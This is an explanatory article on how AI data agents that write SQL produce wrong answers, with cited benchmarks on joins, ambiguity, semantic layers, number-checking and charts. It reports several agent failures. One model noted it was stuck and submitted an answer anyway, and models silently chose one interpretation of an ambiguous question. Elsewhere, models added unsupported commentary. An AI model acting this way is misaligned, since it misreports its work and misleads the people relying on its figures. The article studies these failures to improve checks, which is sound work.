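The query for the largest order finds the maximum across the whole shop, which is Cy's 400 euros, and then looks for an order of that amount in the North. *SDE-SQL* (2025) describes this mismatch between an inner query and the outer query. Here the result is empty, which at least gives the agent a reason to look again. If the shop's largest order had been in the North, the same query would have returned the right answer by luck.

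The fourth condition compares one customer number with a list of two. Most database engines reject this with an error. SQLite, a small engine that many benchmarks use, compares the number with the first value in the list and ignores the rest, so the total covers only Ada. Whether a company notices the faulty query can therefore depend on which engine it uses.

The last condition matches "unpaid" as well as "paid". Ma and colleagues found the same error in agents working on cancer records, where a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and misclassified patients' sex. Another agent looked for a book's year of publication by searching its description for four-digit numbers starting with 19 or 20 and taking the smallest. The descriptions also contained ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, and part of an ISBN can look like a year. A pattern search compares only characters, so it matches any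 text that fits the pattern, whatever the text means.

Agents often add a row limit while they explore a table, to look at a few rows cheaply. If the limit stays in the final query, the total covers only a sample:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM (SELECT amount FROM orders
      WHERE status = 'paid' LIMIT 2) AS sample;
```

With the orders in their usual sequence, this returns 300 euros instead of 700. A limit at the end of the query would do no harm, because it would apply to the single row that holds the total. Ma and colleagues saw an agent restrict a calculation to the first 100 rows when the question covered the whole table. The database has no truncation to report, unlike a tool that cuts off its output, because it did exactly what the query specified.

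### How common each error is

Published figures for each type of error are hard to compare because researchers count different things as errors. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) classified the errors in 930 queries that failed the BIRD test. In 627 cases, the result contained the expected data plus unnecessary columns, usually one. A reader would hardly notice the extra columns, but they make the query fail the standard test. The errors in aggregation were more serious. In 44% of them, the agent confused `MAX`, which returns the largest value, with `COUNT`, which returns the number of rows.

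Mahmud and Kandogan judged that 153 of their 236 queries computed something other than what the user had asked for. Only 13% of those were arithmetic errors like the ones in the loan and fatality rate examples. The largest group, 28%, involved words such as "unusual" or "severe", which have no single definition in a database. In another 26%, the query tested single rows for something that develops over time, such as a sustained negative balance. Faulty plans and faulty implementation together made up 85% of the wrong answers that Ma and colleagues classified, but those categories do not distinguish errors in joins from errors in filters or averages.

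These figures don't show how common fan-outs are relative to other errors, such as faulty filters. The mix of errors at any one company probably depends on its tables, because fan-outs require one-to-many links and placeholder codes cause errors only where a system stores them.

### What automatic checks catch

Software can test for some of these errors without knowing the right answer.

A key-overlap check before a join measures how many values in one column also occur in the other. In the shop, every `customer_id` in `orders` also occurs in `customers`. If the model tried to match `order_id` with `customer_id`, the overlap would be zero. The check also reveals stray spaces and mismatched prefixes. It misses the 800-euro error because every order has matching lines. It can also pass a wrong join when two tables number their rows from 1. The bank query in the first section, for example, matched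 client numbers with account numbers and still found 23 women.

Comparing row counts before and after the join catches the 800-euro error, since two paid orders have become five rows. This check can fail when a join drops one order and duplicates another, so comparing the number of rows with the number of distinct order IDs is safer. But five rows for two orders are harmless if the query adds up item prices, so the software also has to check which table the summed column comes from.

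A required-filter check breaks the query into its clauses and looks for conditions that the company requires. If one rule were that every sales total must exclude refunds, the check would stop the 350-euro answer from the first section. It can enforce only rules that someone has written down, and a crude version would accept `status LIKE '%paid%'` because the query contains a condition on the status. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Testing Conversational Data Agents with Semantic Contract Gating* (2026) recommends this check and the one on row counts, but gives no measurements of how well they work.

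Recalculating the total another way catches the widest range of errors. The item prices on paid northern orders add up to 300 euros, which shows that 800 is wrong. Dividing total paid sales by the number of paid orders gives 233.33, so 275 is wrong too. But both calculations can contain the same mistake. If the model leaves out the refund condition each time, the orders and the item lines both come to 350 euros, and the wrong total seems to be confirmed. The method also raises false alarms when the two results differ for good reasons, such as delivery charges that appear only in the order total.

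| Error | Key overlap | Row counts | Required filters | Second route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join repeats order totals | Misses | Catches | Misses | Catches |
| Join loses rows | Catches | Catches | Misses | Catches if the route avoids the join |
| Average of averages | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Placeholder summed as a value | Misses | Misses | Catches if a rule excludes the code | Usually misses |
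| Dates filtered in one table only | Misses | Misses | Catches if a rule covers both tables | Catches if the route repeats the dates |
| Leftover row limit | Misses | Misses | Misses unless a rule bans limits | Catches |
| Text match too broad | Misses | Misses | Catches if a rule fixes the exact value | Catches if the route uses exact values |
| Refund condition missing | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses if both routes omit it |

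Blanks need a separate check. Convergent Methods, a vendor, recommends measuring the share of blanks in a column before filtering on it, to reveal whether, say, 30% of the statuses are missing. It also suggests having the database engine plan the query before running it, which finds missing tables and mismatched types, though most of those would have raised an error anyway.

Hong and colleagues measured how many wrong queries fixed rules can catch. Their rules compared the query with the question and the schema and did not count rows. One rule flags any query that searches a column for a text value the column does not contain, which would have caught QueryGPT's search for "Finished" trips. Together with error messages from the database engine, the rules caught 6.5% of the wrong queries that GPT-4o wrote for the BIRD questions and never flagged a correct one. A model that the researchers trained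 to recognise errors caught 76% but also flagged about 130 correct queries.

False alarms are harmful if the assistant then rewrites the query, because a model told to correct a correct query tends to change it anyway. When Hong and colleagues applied one common self-correction method to a strong text-to-SQL system, accuracy on BIRD fell from 71% to 61%. It is therefore better to use a failed check to withhold the answer or point to a specific fault than to ask the model in general terms to look again.

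Asking an agent about hazards before it starts work appears to help more than having it criticize its work afterwards. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman gave agents raw data files with hidden traps. In one file, a single field held the names of all the companies in a share index for each date, so a program that read only the first name would produce a normal-looking table for one company. When they added a planning step with questions about such risks, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 90% of them, up from about 74%. Retrying after self-criticism contributed only about 6% of the improvement in its scores.

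If a company saves and reuses a query, an engineer can test it more strictly by running it on a tiny made-up database, like the shop's, and working out the right answer by hand. *Silent SQL Errors in AI-Generated Code* recommends this for mismatched date filters in particular. The test is less useful for a data agent, which writes a new query for each question, so earlier tests may not cover the query it runs next.

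## Questions and columns with more than one meaning

If the manager asks for "sales in the North" instead of "paid sales", the shop's assistant can return 300 euros, which leaves out Ada's refunded order, or 350, which includes it. Both queries are valid SQL that adds up the right column, and an engineer reviewing them would find no mistake in either. The right answer depends on whether this shop counts refunds as sales, which the schema doesn't record. The finance team would probably want 300, but someone studying demand might want 350, since Ada did place the order.

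Most of the mistakes that the better models still make come from misunderstanding the question or the data. In *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex with three successive models on two sets of data questions. With the newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, few failures came from running tools badly. More than 60% came from misreading the task, using the wrong table, field or measure, or confusing identifiers. That share is approximate because GPT-5.6 Sol itself classified the failures.

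### Where the definition is missing

An ambiguous question has several reasonable readings, and only the person who asked can choose between them. *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-SQL systems that can talk to the user, requires each ambiguous question to have more than one valid interpretation and to be unanswerable without clarification.

A question may be ambiguous about how to calculate the answer. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) uses the example of "the average rental price per day" for films. Suppose two films cost 6 dollars each to rent, one for two days and the other for six. Their daily prices are 3 dollars and 1 dollar, which average 2 dollars. Dividing the average price by the average rental period gives 1.50 dollars. The wording allows both methods, whereas an average of averages is wrong when a question asks for the average across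 all reviews.

The choice of how to average can change a published conclusion. Xu and colleagues describe an influential study that reported that high public debt slows growth. The study averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries. With corrected data and equal weight for each year, average growth in high-debt countries was 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%.

An undocumented business rule is different, because the company has already settled the matter but hasn't written it where the model can read it. In *Analytics Agent Bench*, Sikaria (2026) describes an agent whose estimate of the potential business influenced by a conference was 4.4 times too high. The marketing team knew to count each customer account once, to count only deals that began after the event, and to leave out people who registered but never came, but none of these rules were in the tables. Ma and colleagues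 heard of similar private definitions when they interviewed companies, such as a "power user" who is above the 80th percentile in feature use, manages several projects and logs in often. Departments may also have different rules. Snowflake's *The Agent Context Layer for Trustworthy Data Agents* warns that the finance system and the customer database can both be trusted sources and still disagree.

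A column can also stop meaning what its name suggests. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, give an illustrative example based on a pattern they have seen in practice. A user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The query counts the rows whose location column names that state and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in the column years ago and the state now appears only in the first characters of the site identifier. Measuring the share of blanks in the column might raise suspicion, but it would not show where the state is now recorded. Running the question again would probably return 2 again.

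Finally, some questions can't be answered from the data, such as the one in the first section about profit in the North. The costs are missing, and defining "profit" more clearly would not supply them. The model may wrongly substitute something it can calculate, such as sales.

| Problem | Example in the shop | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | "Sales" could include refunds or not | The person who asked |
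| Undocumented rule | Finance always leaves out refunds, but only its staff know | A colleague, or a written definition |
| Changed column | Staff now put the region in the customer number and leave `region` blank | Whoever maintains the table |
| Unanswerable question | Profit in the North | New data on costs |

### Choosing one reading without mentioning the other

If a model can't determine which figure the manager wants, it can at least mention that there are two. Xu and colleagues tested whether models do this. They wrote sets of three requests that were identical except for one choice in the calculation. Two specified different readings, and the third left the choice open. The test was generous, because the instructions told the models to state their assumptions and supply SQL for other interpretations.

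The four models were GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. On 204 sets, they mentioned the choice between readings in 38% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. In the sets where a model had shown it could compute both readings, it gave both only 15% to 58% of the time. For the rental question, all four averaged the daily prices. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna noted the choice, but only Sonnet 5.5 also gave the other figure.

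The models rarely left out a reading because they couldn't write the SQL for it. In 72% to 94% of the sets where a model left out a reading, it computed that reading correctly when asked for it alone. The models also almost never raised a choice that the wording had already settled, so misplaced caution about clear questions doesn't explain the omissions either.

Standard benchmarks give developers little reason to fix this, because they count only one answer per question as correct. Xu and colleagues found 156 questions in the BIRD benchmark, about one in ten, whose answer depends on a choice the question leaves open. For 79 of these, both readings were valid. On those 79, the four models scored 25% when only BIRD's reference answer counted as correct and 57% when the answer to either reading did.

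Commercial assistants handle ambiguous questions differently. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects a question that its classifier marks as ambiguous. Databricks' Genie asks for clarification where the people who set it up have told it to, and Microsoft's Fabric data agent also depends on such instructions. When these products answer an ambiguous question, they choose one reading and state it. That helps a manager who knows there was another reading, but one who has never thought about refunds could easily skim past "excluding refunds".

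An assistant can instead answer both ways. The shop's assistant could reply "300 euros without refunds, 350 with them", and the manager wouldn't have to write back. Xu and colleagues had a model first decide whether a request left a choice open, and then compute the answer for each reading in a separate call. The share of open requests for which it supplied every reading was 29 to 63 percentage points higher than when it gave a single answer, with no loss of precision on clear requests. In simulated conversations, this approach also needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question.

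This works well for one choice with two outcomes. Three such choices give eight possible figures, and a clarifying question is then easier for the reader. The model also can't list a reading it has no way of guessing, such as the marketing team's rule about deals that began after the conference.

### When agents can ask a person

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for missing facts. Half of its 300 tasks are in software engineering and half are SQL questions adapted from BIRD. In each SQL task, annotators took about four facts that the agent needed and removed them, made them vague or contradicted them. One question asks for "quick" pit stops in motor racing without giving a time limit. Another asks about countries "in the Middle East", but users differ on which countries those are. A third asks about schools in northern California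 but names southern ones.

The agents could explore the schema, search business notes, run SQL and call a tool named `ask_human`, which was actually another language model with a list of the missing facts. The tool returned a fact if the question targeted it, and "irrelevant question" otherwise. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with all facts supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that targeted a missing fact |
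|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The researchers kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without a tool for asking a person. Against that baseline, the tool noticeably helped three of the four models, but even the best solved less than half of what it could with full information.

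These pass rates exaggerate the problem for everyday questions. An agent had to ask about every missing fact in a task to pass, so one that asked about three out of four still failed. A manager's question may be missing only one fact, so the share of missing facts that each agent asked about is probably a better guide to how it would handle such questions. The models differ widely on that measure.

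The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing and continued with a wrong assumption. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many broad questions that missed the point. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

When Claude Opus 4.6 had the question and the `ask_human` tool but no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps become visible only when the agent looks at the data and finds, for example, seven similar rating columns and no note on which one is the overall rating. An assistant that can ask questions only before it has looked at the data would miss them.

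Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, to ask better clarifying questions. On 120 tasks, they rewarded each question that addressed missing information and gave a smaller penalty for each one that didn't. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on SQL alone also improved its questions in software tasks.

Commercial models have improved greatly since the paper appeared in April. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* lists combined scores for SQL and software tasks. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 80, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77. GPT-6 Astra had 65, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 38. A current assistant is thus much more likely to ask than the table above suggests, but a real colleague may not know the rule or may take a day to answer.

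### How a semantic layer works

A company can avoid asking the same question again and again by writing the answer down once. A semantic layer is a maintained set of definitions that connects business terms to the tables. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes it as a formal mapping that contains the agreed definitions of measures and limits which joins and filters a query may use. For the shop, in simplified notation, it might look like this:

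```yaml
measure: sales
  calculation: SUM(orders.amount)
  condition: orders.status = 'paid'

dimension: region
  column: customers.region

join: orders to customers
  match: customer_id
  type: many orders to one customer
```

A measure is a quantity the company calculates, and a dimension is something it can filter or group by. When the manager asks for sales in the North, the model reads the list of measures and dimensions and chooses `sales`, with `region` set to "North". Ordinary software then looks up the definitions and writes the SQL, so the model can't leave out the refund condition. The resulting query is the same one that returned 300 in the first section.

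*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) describes this arrangement at dbt Labs, which sells it. The company's software, MetricFlow, builds the query by fixed rules, so the same choice of measure and dimensions always gives the same calculation. If a question falls outside the definitions, such as a request for profit when the shop has no `profit` measure, the user sees an error.

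The model still has to choose the right definition. If the shop defines both `sales` and `gross_sales`, the model could match "turnover" to either, and the query will run without error. The model also doesn't always recognise when none of the definitions fits. *GROUND* (2026) found that even with approved definitions in place, whether a model notices an undefined measure and decides to ask about it is a matter of probability and varies by model. If a definition is wrong, everyone in the company gets the same wrong figure.

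Some companies use the term more loosely, for a document that the model reads before writing its own SQL. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, say that either version should contain formulas and joins, and should also state which table is authoritative for which kind of question, what placeholder codes mean, and how to read vague phrases. "Last quarter", for example, might count back from today or from the latest date in the data. "Inventory" might mean the most recent daily count, so adding up the daily counts would give a meaningless total. With a document, however, the model can still misapply a definition it has read.

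Human experts need this information too. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite an early result from BIRD, in which adding a sentence of background knowledge to each question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 35% to 55% and human experts' accuracy from 72% to 93%.

### What the tests found

Several groups have compared assistants with and without this kind of help. In the table, "baseline" means the model wrote SQL from the schema or explored the database on its own.

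| Test | Who ran it | Questions | Baseline | With added definitions or context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganz and Perigaud, original tables | dbt Labs, a seller | 11, each run 20 times | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Ganz and Perigaud, improved tables | dbt Labs, a seller | The same 11 | 84–90% | 98–100% |
| PromptQL, in Ma and colleagues | Hasura, its seller | 54, each run 5 times | 44% | 51% |
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | Cube, a seller | 100 | 46–51% | 68–69% |
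| Sikaria, descriptions of the data | A team testing its own software | 107 | 32% | Up to 44% |
| Sikaria, past SQL | The same team | The same 107 | 32% | 70–83% |

The dbt test used a sample insurance database and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. With the original tables, the semantic layer covered eight of the eleven questions. Both models answered those eight correctly in every run with the layer, but in only 51% to 63% of runs when they wrote their own SQL. The layer answered none of the other three questions because they needed longer chains of joins than MetricFlow supported. GPT-5.3-Codex answered all three correctly in every run when it wrote its own SQL.

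Ganz and Perigaud then had a language model design three extra tables, which joined some of the originals in advance, so that the layer could answer all eleven questions. The higher scores therefore show how well a layer handles the questions it was built for, not how well it would handle new ones. Cleaner tables alone raised the accuracy of free SQL by 20 to 26 points, and using the layer added another 8 to 16.

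Ganz and Perigaud's claim that the layer "never silently returns wrong data" is too strong, because it assumes that the model picks the right measure. In their preliminary runs, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered only about 87% of the questions within the layer's scope.

The PromptQL comparison appeared in the March 2026 version of Ma and colleagues' benchmark paper. Co-authors from Hasura, which makes PromptQL, tested it against a standard agent, running both with Claude Opus 4.6. PromptQL scored higher on seven of the twelve datasets and lower on three. It did best where the hard part was finding the right data, and scored 80% on one set of business reviews, compared with the standard agent's 40%. On a set of two questions about software packages, it scored zero and the standard agent scored 40%. Hasura calls what PromptQL builds a semantic layer, but it consists of table links, column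 descriptions and data characteristics gathered by profiling the databases. PromptQL also has its own prompts and control software, so the 7-point gain is evidence for the whole package and little evidence on whether agreed business definitions help.

In Cube's test, which is closer to the question, Rumiantsau and Fokeev gave three models a retail database, with and without a hand-written document of about two pages (4 kilobytes). The document raised accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points, and the models did not differ significantly from one another with or without it. Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong with the document.

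Patel and colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford found evidence that context helps. They had GPT-5.6 Sol study 12 sample questions from Ma and colleagues' benchmark and write notes for itself. About 2.5 kilobytes of notes aimed at accuracy, which cost $1.09 to produce, raised its score on the remaining questions by 19 points. A 162-kilobyte description of the schema took almost an hour to write and slightly lowered the score.

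Sikaria's team found a similar pattern when it put 107 real questions about its own sales and marketing data to an agent, more than 150 times in all, changing only the context. Documentation, hand-written semantic views and an ontology (a formal map of concepts and how they relate) brought accuracy to 44% at best. Three setups that showed the agent SQL from analysts' past work scored between 70% and 83%. The difference was largest on the 61 questions that needed a join, where accuracy rose from 11% with the bare schema to 82%. Past queries contain decisions, such as which accounts to leave out, that column descriptions usually omit.

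The best setup used measure definitions that the team's software had extracted from past queries and checked against the database, so the test is not a clean comparison between past queries and definitions. The same measures gave 84% accuracy when written as SQL and 75% when written in English.

The query log may help less elsewhere. The questions came from dashboards, business reviews and requests to analysts, so the log may already have held close matches for many of them. A new company, or a new kind of question, has no such history. The agent also wrote its own SQL in every run, so the low scores for semantic views don't apply to dbt's arrangement, where software builds the query.

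No independent group has yet compared all these options on the same data. Omni, another seller, tested its agent on 100 of its own questions and told readers that they "have no particular reason to believe us either". Some products come with no figures. *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* (Kerner, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched its data agent for businesses in September without a published test, in the same week that Databricks released one.

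### Fixed definitions, free queries or past queries

Supporters of fixed definitions care most about how an assistant fails, which accuracy scores tend not to show. Both dbt and Sikaria counted a refusal as a miss. In dbt's first comparison, the layer missed 27% of the runs, all on questions it did not cover, and the user would have seen an error. Free SQL missed 35%, and Ganz and Perigaud describe its typical failure as a plausible but incorrect answer. For a figure that will go to the board or an auditor, the difference between an error and a plausible wrong answer matters more than the 8-point difference in scores.

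The main arguments against such a layer are its limited coverage and the work of maintaining it. People ask questions that nobody foresaw, and a layer that refuses a quarter of them will send users back to the analysts. Lian, Li and colleagues note in *CoeusBI* that commercial products still rely mostly on people to define measures. Their system at Baidu avoids some of this work by automatically preparing pre-joined tables. Sikaria estimates that his hand-built setups took about 160 hours of work, and they scored near the bottom.

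Definitions also go out of date. Patel and colleagues point out that changing one business term can invalidate notes elsewhere that aren't explicitly linked to it. If the shop introduces partial refunds, its condition `status = 'paid'` may become wrong without warning, and the layer will keep returning the old calculation every time.

Using past queries takes less writing, but they have the same weakness. If an analyst wrote a query before the organisation stopped filling in its location column, an agent that reused it would again find 2 sites instead of 213. A query log can also contain both finance's and marketing's definitions of "sales", with no indication of which one the company prefers. Someone still has to decide, though approving a definition taken from a working query is quicker than writing one from scratch.

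Ganz and Perigaud recommend using both methods, with the semantic layer for important figures and free SQL for exploration and for questions the layer can't answer. This is sensible, provided the assistant tells the user which method it used. Otherwise the manager who asks for profit in the North may not know that the layer couldn't answer and that the figure came from a query the model wrote itself.

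## Errors made when the result is written up or charted

Suppose the shop's assistant has picked the right tables, left out refunds as the finance team does, and run a correct query. The query returns two rows, 300 for the North and 400 for the South. The manager can still receive a wrong figure, because the model can make a mistake when it turns those rows into a sentence or a chart.

### From rows to sentences

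The simplest mistake is miscopying a figure, such as writing 330 when the database returned 300. This may be more likely when the true figure looks odd. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a model read a deliberately altered drug dose and sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. Soni similarly suggests that remembered share prices compete with a tool's figures. If they are right, an assistant is more likely to miscopy the figure for an unusually bad month, which is when the manager most needs the true number.

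The model can report the wrong unit because the database returns a number without one. If the shop stored its amounts in cents, the same query would return 30,000 for the North, and the model could report "30,000 euros". A column name such as `amount_cents` would make this error less likely.

The model gets a percentage wrong when it divides by the wrong figure. If the North's sales are 300 euros and the South's are 400, the South sold 33% more than the North, because the 100-euro difference is divided by the North's sales. Dividing by the South's sales gives 25%, which is how much less the North sold, so it would be wrong to write that the South sold 25% more.

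A model may calculate a percentage or add up rows itself as it writes, instead of running another query. The risk of a mistake presumably grows with the number of rows.

A model can also report wrong totals when it receives only part of a long result. In Venkat and Anjali's system, the query tool shows the model at most 100 rows. Suppose the shop grows to 250 paid orders of 40 euros each. A query that lists them correctly finds all 250, but a model that adds up only the rows it receives will report 4,000 euros instead of 10,000. It may also report that there were 100 orders. A second query with `SUM(amount)` and `COUNT(*)` avoids both errors because it returns the totals in one row, however many orders there are.

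### Empty results

An empty result may mean that nothing happened or that the query searched the wrong data, and the two are easy to confuse in SQL. If no order matches, `COUNT(*)` returns 0, `SUM(amount)` returns NULL, and a query that groups sales by region returns no rows. A model can report any of these as "sales were zero". If the manager asks about the West, where the shop has no customers, "I found no customers in the West" is a better answer than "0 euros" because it lets the manager notice a misspelt or renamed region.

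Venkat and Anjali found that in two runs of GPT-5.1 on the BIRD questions, answers whose final query returned no rows were right only 6.5% and 3.2% of the time. On the Spider benchmark, where they expected a similar pattern, 73% of such answers were right, compared with 93% of all answers. They suggest that the correct answer to some Spider questions may be an empty result, since its databases are small. An assistant should therefore investigate an empty result before reporting it, but shouldn't assume that it is wrong.

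Their own system once handled this well. A user asked how much water an organisation used, and the model joined two tables on a guessed column and got no results. Its reply listed the tables it had checked and explained that, because water is such a common chemical, the join was more likely to be broken than the organisation was to have used none.

### Comments the rows do not support

Models often add remarks that nobody asked for. In Venkat and Anjali's test, 23.8% of the BIRD answers contained commentary that the data did not support, according to the model that graded them. One answer included the remark "Super Strength appears frequently in the dataset", based on a single count. A count can't show that something is frequent without another number to compare it with.

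The system's instructions were part of the cause, because they required the model to add comparisons and interpretation to every answer. An assistant without that instruction would probably comment less. Most answers with such remarks still had the right main figure, so the remarks don't reliably indicate whether that figure is correct. They also distorted the system's confidence score.

In the shop example, the model might write "The South outperformed the North thanks to stronger demand". The rows show that the South sold more, but not why. They also don't show that the South's 400 euros came from a single order, which is weak evidence of strong demand. To support a causal claim, the assistant would need other data, such as prices, advertising or sales over time.

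### A rule for checking numbers in the text

Software can check the figures in an answer by looking for each one in the query results. Venkat and Anjali publish an exact rule for this. Take a number *x* that the model has written with *d* decimal places. The rule counts it as supported if there is a value *c* for which

|*x* − *c*| ≤ ½ × 10<sup>−*d*</sup>

where *c* may be any returned value, any returned value times 100, or the number of rows. In words, the written number must lie within half a unit of its last decimal place. Multiplying by 100 allows the model to write a returned 0.43 as 43%. The rule ignores numbers that appear in the question or in the hint that comes with it, as well as the whole numbers from 1 to 5.

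For the average paid order across the whole shop, the database returns 233.3333. If the model writes "233.33 euros", *d* is 2 and the margin is 0.005. The difference is about 0.003, so the number passes. If the model gets a digit wrong and writes "223.33 euros", the difference is about 10 and the number fails. In its original design, the system withheld the whole answer if even one number failed.

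To test the rule, the researchers changed one number in each of 60 correct answers. The system withheld all 60. The test was easy because they always chose a replacement that appeared in none of the returned rows, which is what the rule looks for. A real mistake may match another value by chance. If a query returns 100 different whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, a random whole number in that range has about a one in ten chance of matching one of them.

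The rule also can't tell what a number refers to. The table applies it to five sentences that a model might write from the two regional totals, 300 and 400:

| Sentence | True? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| "Paid sales were 400 euros in the North and 300 in the South" | No | Passes, because both values are in the rows |
| "Paid sales in the North were 30,000 euros" | No | Passes, because 300 × 100 is 30,000 |
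| "The South sold 4 times as much as the North" | No | Passes, because the rule ignores 4 |
| "Paid sales came to 700 euros in total" | Yes | Fails, because 700 is not in the rows |
| "The South sold 33% more than the North" | Yes | Fails, because 33 is not in the rows |

The two failures at the bottom are false alarms, but they are useful if they make the assistant run a query for every total and percentage it reports, because the model then doesn't need to do arithmetic itself. The errors at the top are more serious. If the shop stored its amounts in cents, the rule would accept the wrong "30,000 euros" and reject the correct "300 euros". It would also accept "0 euros" when a grouped query returns no rows, because the row count is 0.

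Correct numbers with the wrong label also occur outside made-up examples. Rosidi (2026), in *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, asked for the average delivery time in a file of 40 orders, and the model answered 2.6 days. That is the average time from shipping to delivery. The average time from order to delivery, which is how long a customer waits, is 6.09 days. Rosidi treats 6.09 as the only right answer, though a warehouse manager might well want 2.6. "2.6 days from shipping to delivery" would have served both readers. Neither average includes the 18 orders that had not yet shipped, and the answer should have mentioned them.

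The label can be wrong because the query measured the wrong thing. When asked about the organisation's water use, the system first answered 329,949 pounds for 2024, with a chart. The query had returned every figure in the text, so the rule did not catch the error. But the tables held the weight of stored products that contain water. After an expert defined use as the weight of the water itself in products handed out, a new query gave 2,619 pounds for the 2024 fiscal year. The two figures cover different periods and nobody has reconciled them, so the difference between them does not measure the size of the error.

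### Stricter checks

Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, proposes a stricter check in which the model must attach each number to a record of its measure, place, period, value and unit. The software that displays the answer then compares the number with its record and marks it as verified only if they match. A number without a record appears without a mark.

This prevents a wrong number from passing because it happens to match some other cell, and the recorded unit allows cents to be converted properly. But the model still writes the words around the number, so it could attach the North's record to a sentence about the South. A reader would notice only by opening the details behind the mark. Whether a number counts as verified also depends on how much rounding the organisation allows. In one of Solatorio's examples, economic growth of 5.7% appears as 6% and still counts as verified, because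 the policy allows rounding to a whole number.

Asking the model to check its own report is easier, but less reliable. Rosidi returned answers to GPT-5.6 models, warned them that the numbers were going to executives, and told them to verify everything. One review corrected a row count but approved a backwards conclusion. Another changed a right answer into a wrong one. The test covered only three files, but its results match what Hong and colleagues found when models tried to correct their own SQL.

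### Four choices behind a chart

To draw a chart, an assistant has to choose the data, the aggregation, the chart type and the axes. Each choice can be wrong while the chart still looks professional.

Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, tested language models on data from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistics office. One task was to chart the number of newborn boys and girls by region in the Caribbean Netherlands. Claude 3.5 averaged the whole territory into a single result, so its chart didn't show the regions. GPT-4 grouped the births by year instead of region and drew them as a line. Llama 3.1 also grouped by year, and drew the girls' bars over the boys', which hid the boys' bars wherever they were shorter. Of the four models compared, only o1 drew grouped bars for each region.

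The data was often wrong before a model started drawing the chart. The researchers' search tool ranked the expected table first for only 36% of questions, although many of the tables it ranked first instead held similar data.

Aggregation errors are hard to see in a finished chart. The shop's total paid sales are 300 euros in the North and 400 in the South, while its average paid order is 150 and 400 euros respectively. A chart of either pair could plausibly be titled "Sales by region", but the manager would draw very different conclusions from each.

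The best chart type depends partly on the user's question. *SqlToViz* (2026) tested software that picks a chart type from a query and its result, without seeing the question. On 7,097 examples, the software picked the type the user had asked for only 28.6% of the time. Always picking a bar chart would have scored 76.3% because most of the examples asked for bars, so a high score for chart type can mean very little.

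A chart's axis can mislead even if everything else is right. Suppose the assistant draws the shop's regional sales totals as bars on an axis that starts at 250. The North's total is 300 and the South's is 400, so their bars have heights of 50 and 150. The South's bar is three times as tall, although its sales are only a third higher.

| Axis starts at | Height of North bar | Height of South bar | South bar compared with North |
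|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 400 | 1.33 times as tall |
| 200 | 100 | 200 | 2 times as tall |
| 250 | 50 | 150 | 3 times as tall |

Suleymanli and colleagues list axes that do not start at zero among the common flaws in their models' charts. This is nearly always a mistake in a bar chart, because readers compare the lengths of the bars. A check on the numbers would not catch it, because bars for 300 and 400 would still have the right labels. A line chart of a share price or a temperature may reasonably start higher, since readers mostly look at how the line moves. The researchers also saw time periods out of order because the data stored them as text.

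Some distortions are deliberate. *ChartAttack* (2026) examines how vulnerable models are to people who prompt them to produce misleading charts, and includes 18,200 examples. The examples illustrate how someone could misuse a chart-making assistant, but they don't measure how often an assistant misleads by accident.

### What the chart benchmarks found

Older benchmarks mostly assumed that each question had one right chart. According to *nvBench 2.0* (2025), nvBench paired questions with charts, and VisEval (2024) filtered out its ambiguous and faulty questions. nvBench 2.0 deliberately includes ambiguous questions and lists several valid charts for each. More recent tests use messier data and also check the charted numbers. In these tests, assistants have more trouble with the data than with drawing the chart.

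Suleymanli and colleagues gave eight models 25 questions and marked each chart on 22 yes-or-no points, which they converted into scores out of 10. The best model in a single attempt, o1, scored 9.0 for its code, 7.5 for the chart's appearance and 7.4 for the data. Claude 3.7, which could run its code, look at the chart and try again, scored 9.8, 8.9 and 9.4. The results don't include scores for Claude 3.7 when limited to one attempt, so some of that gain may come from the newer model. Adding advice on good chart design to o1's instructions raised the appearance score slightly, to 7.8, but lowered the data score to 7.0.

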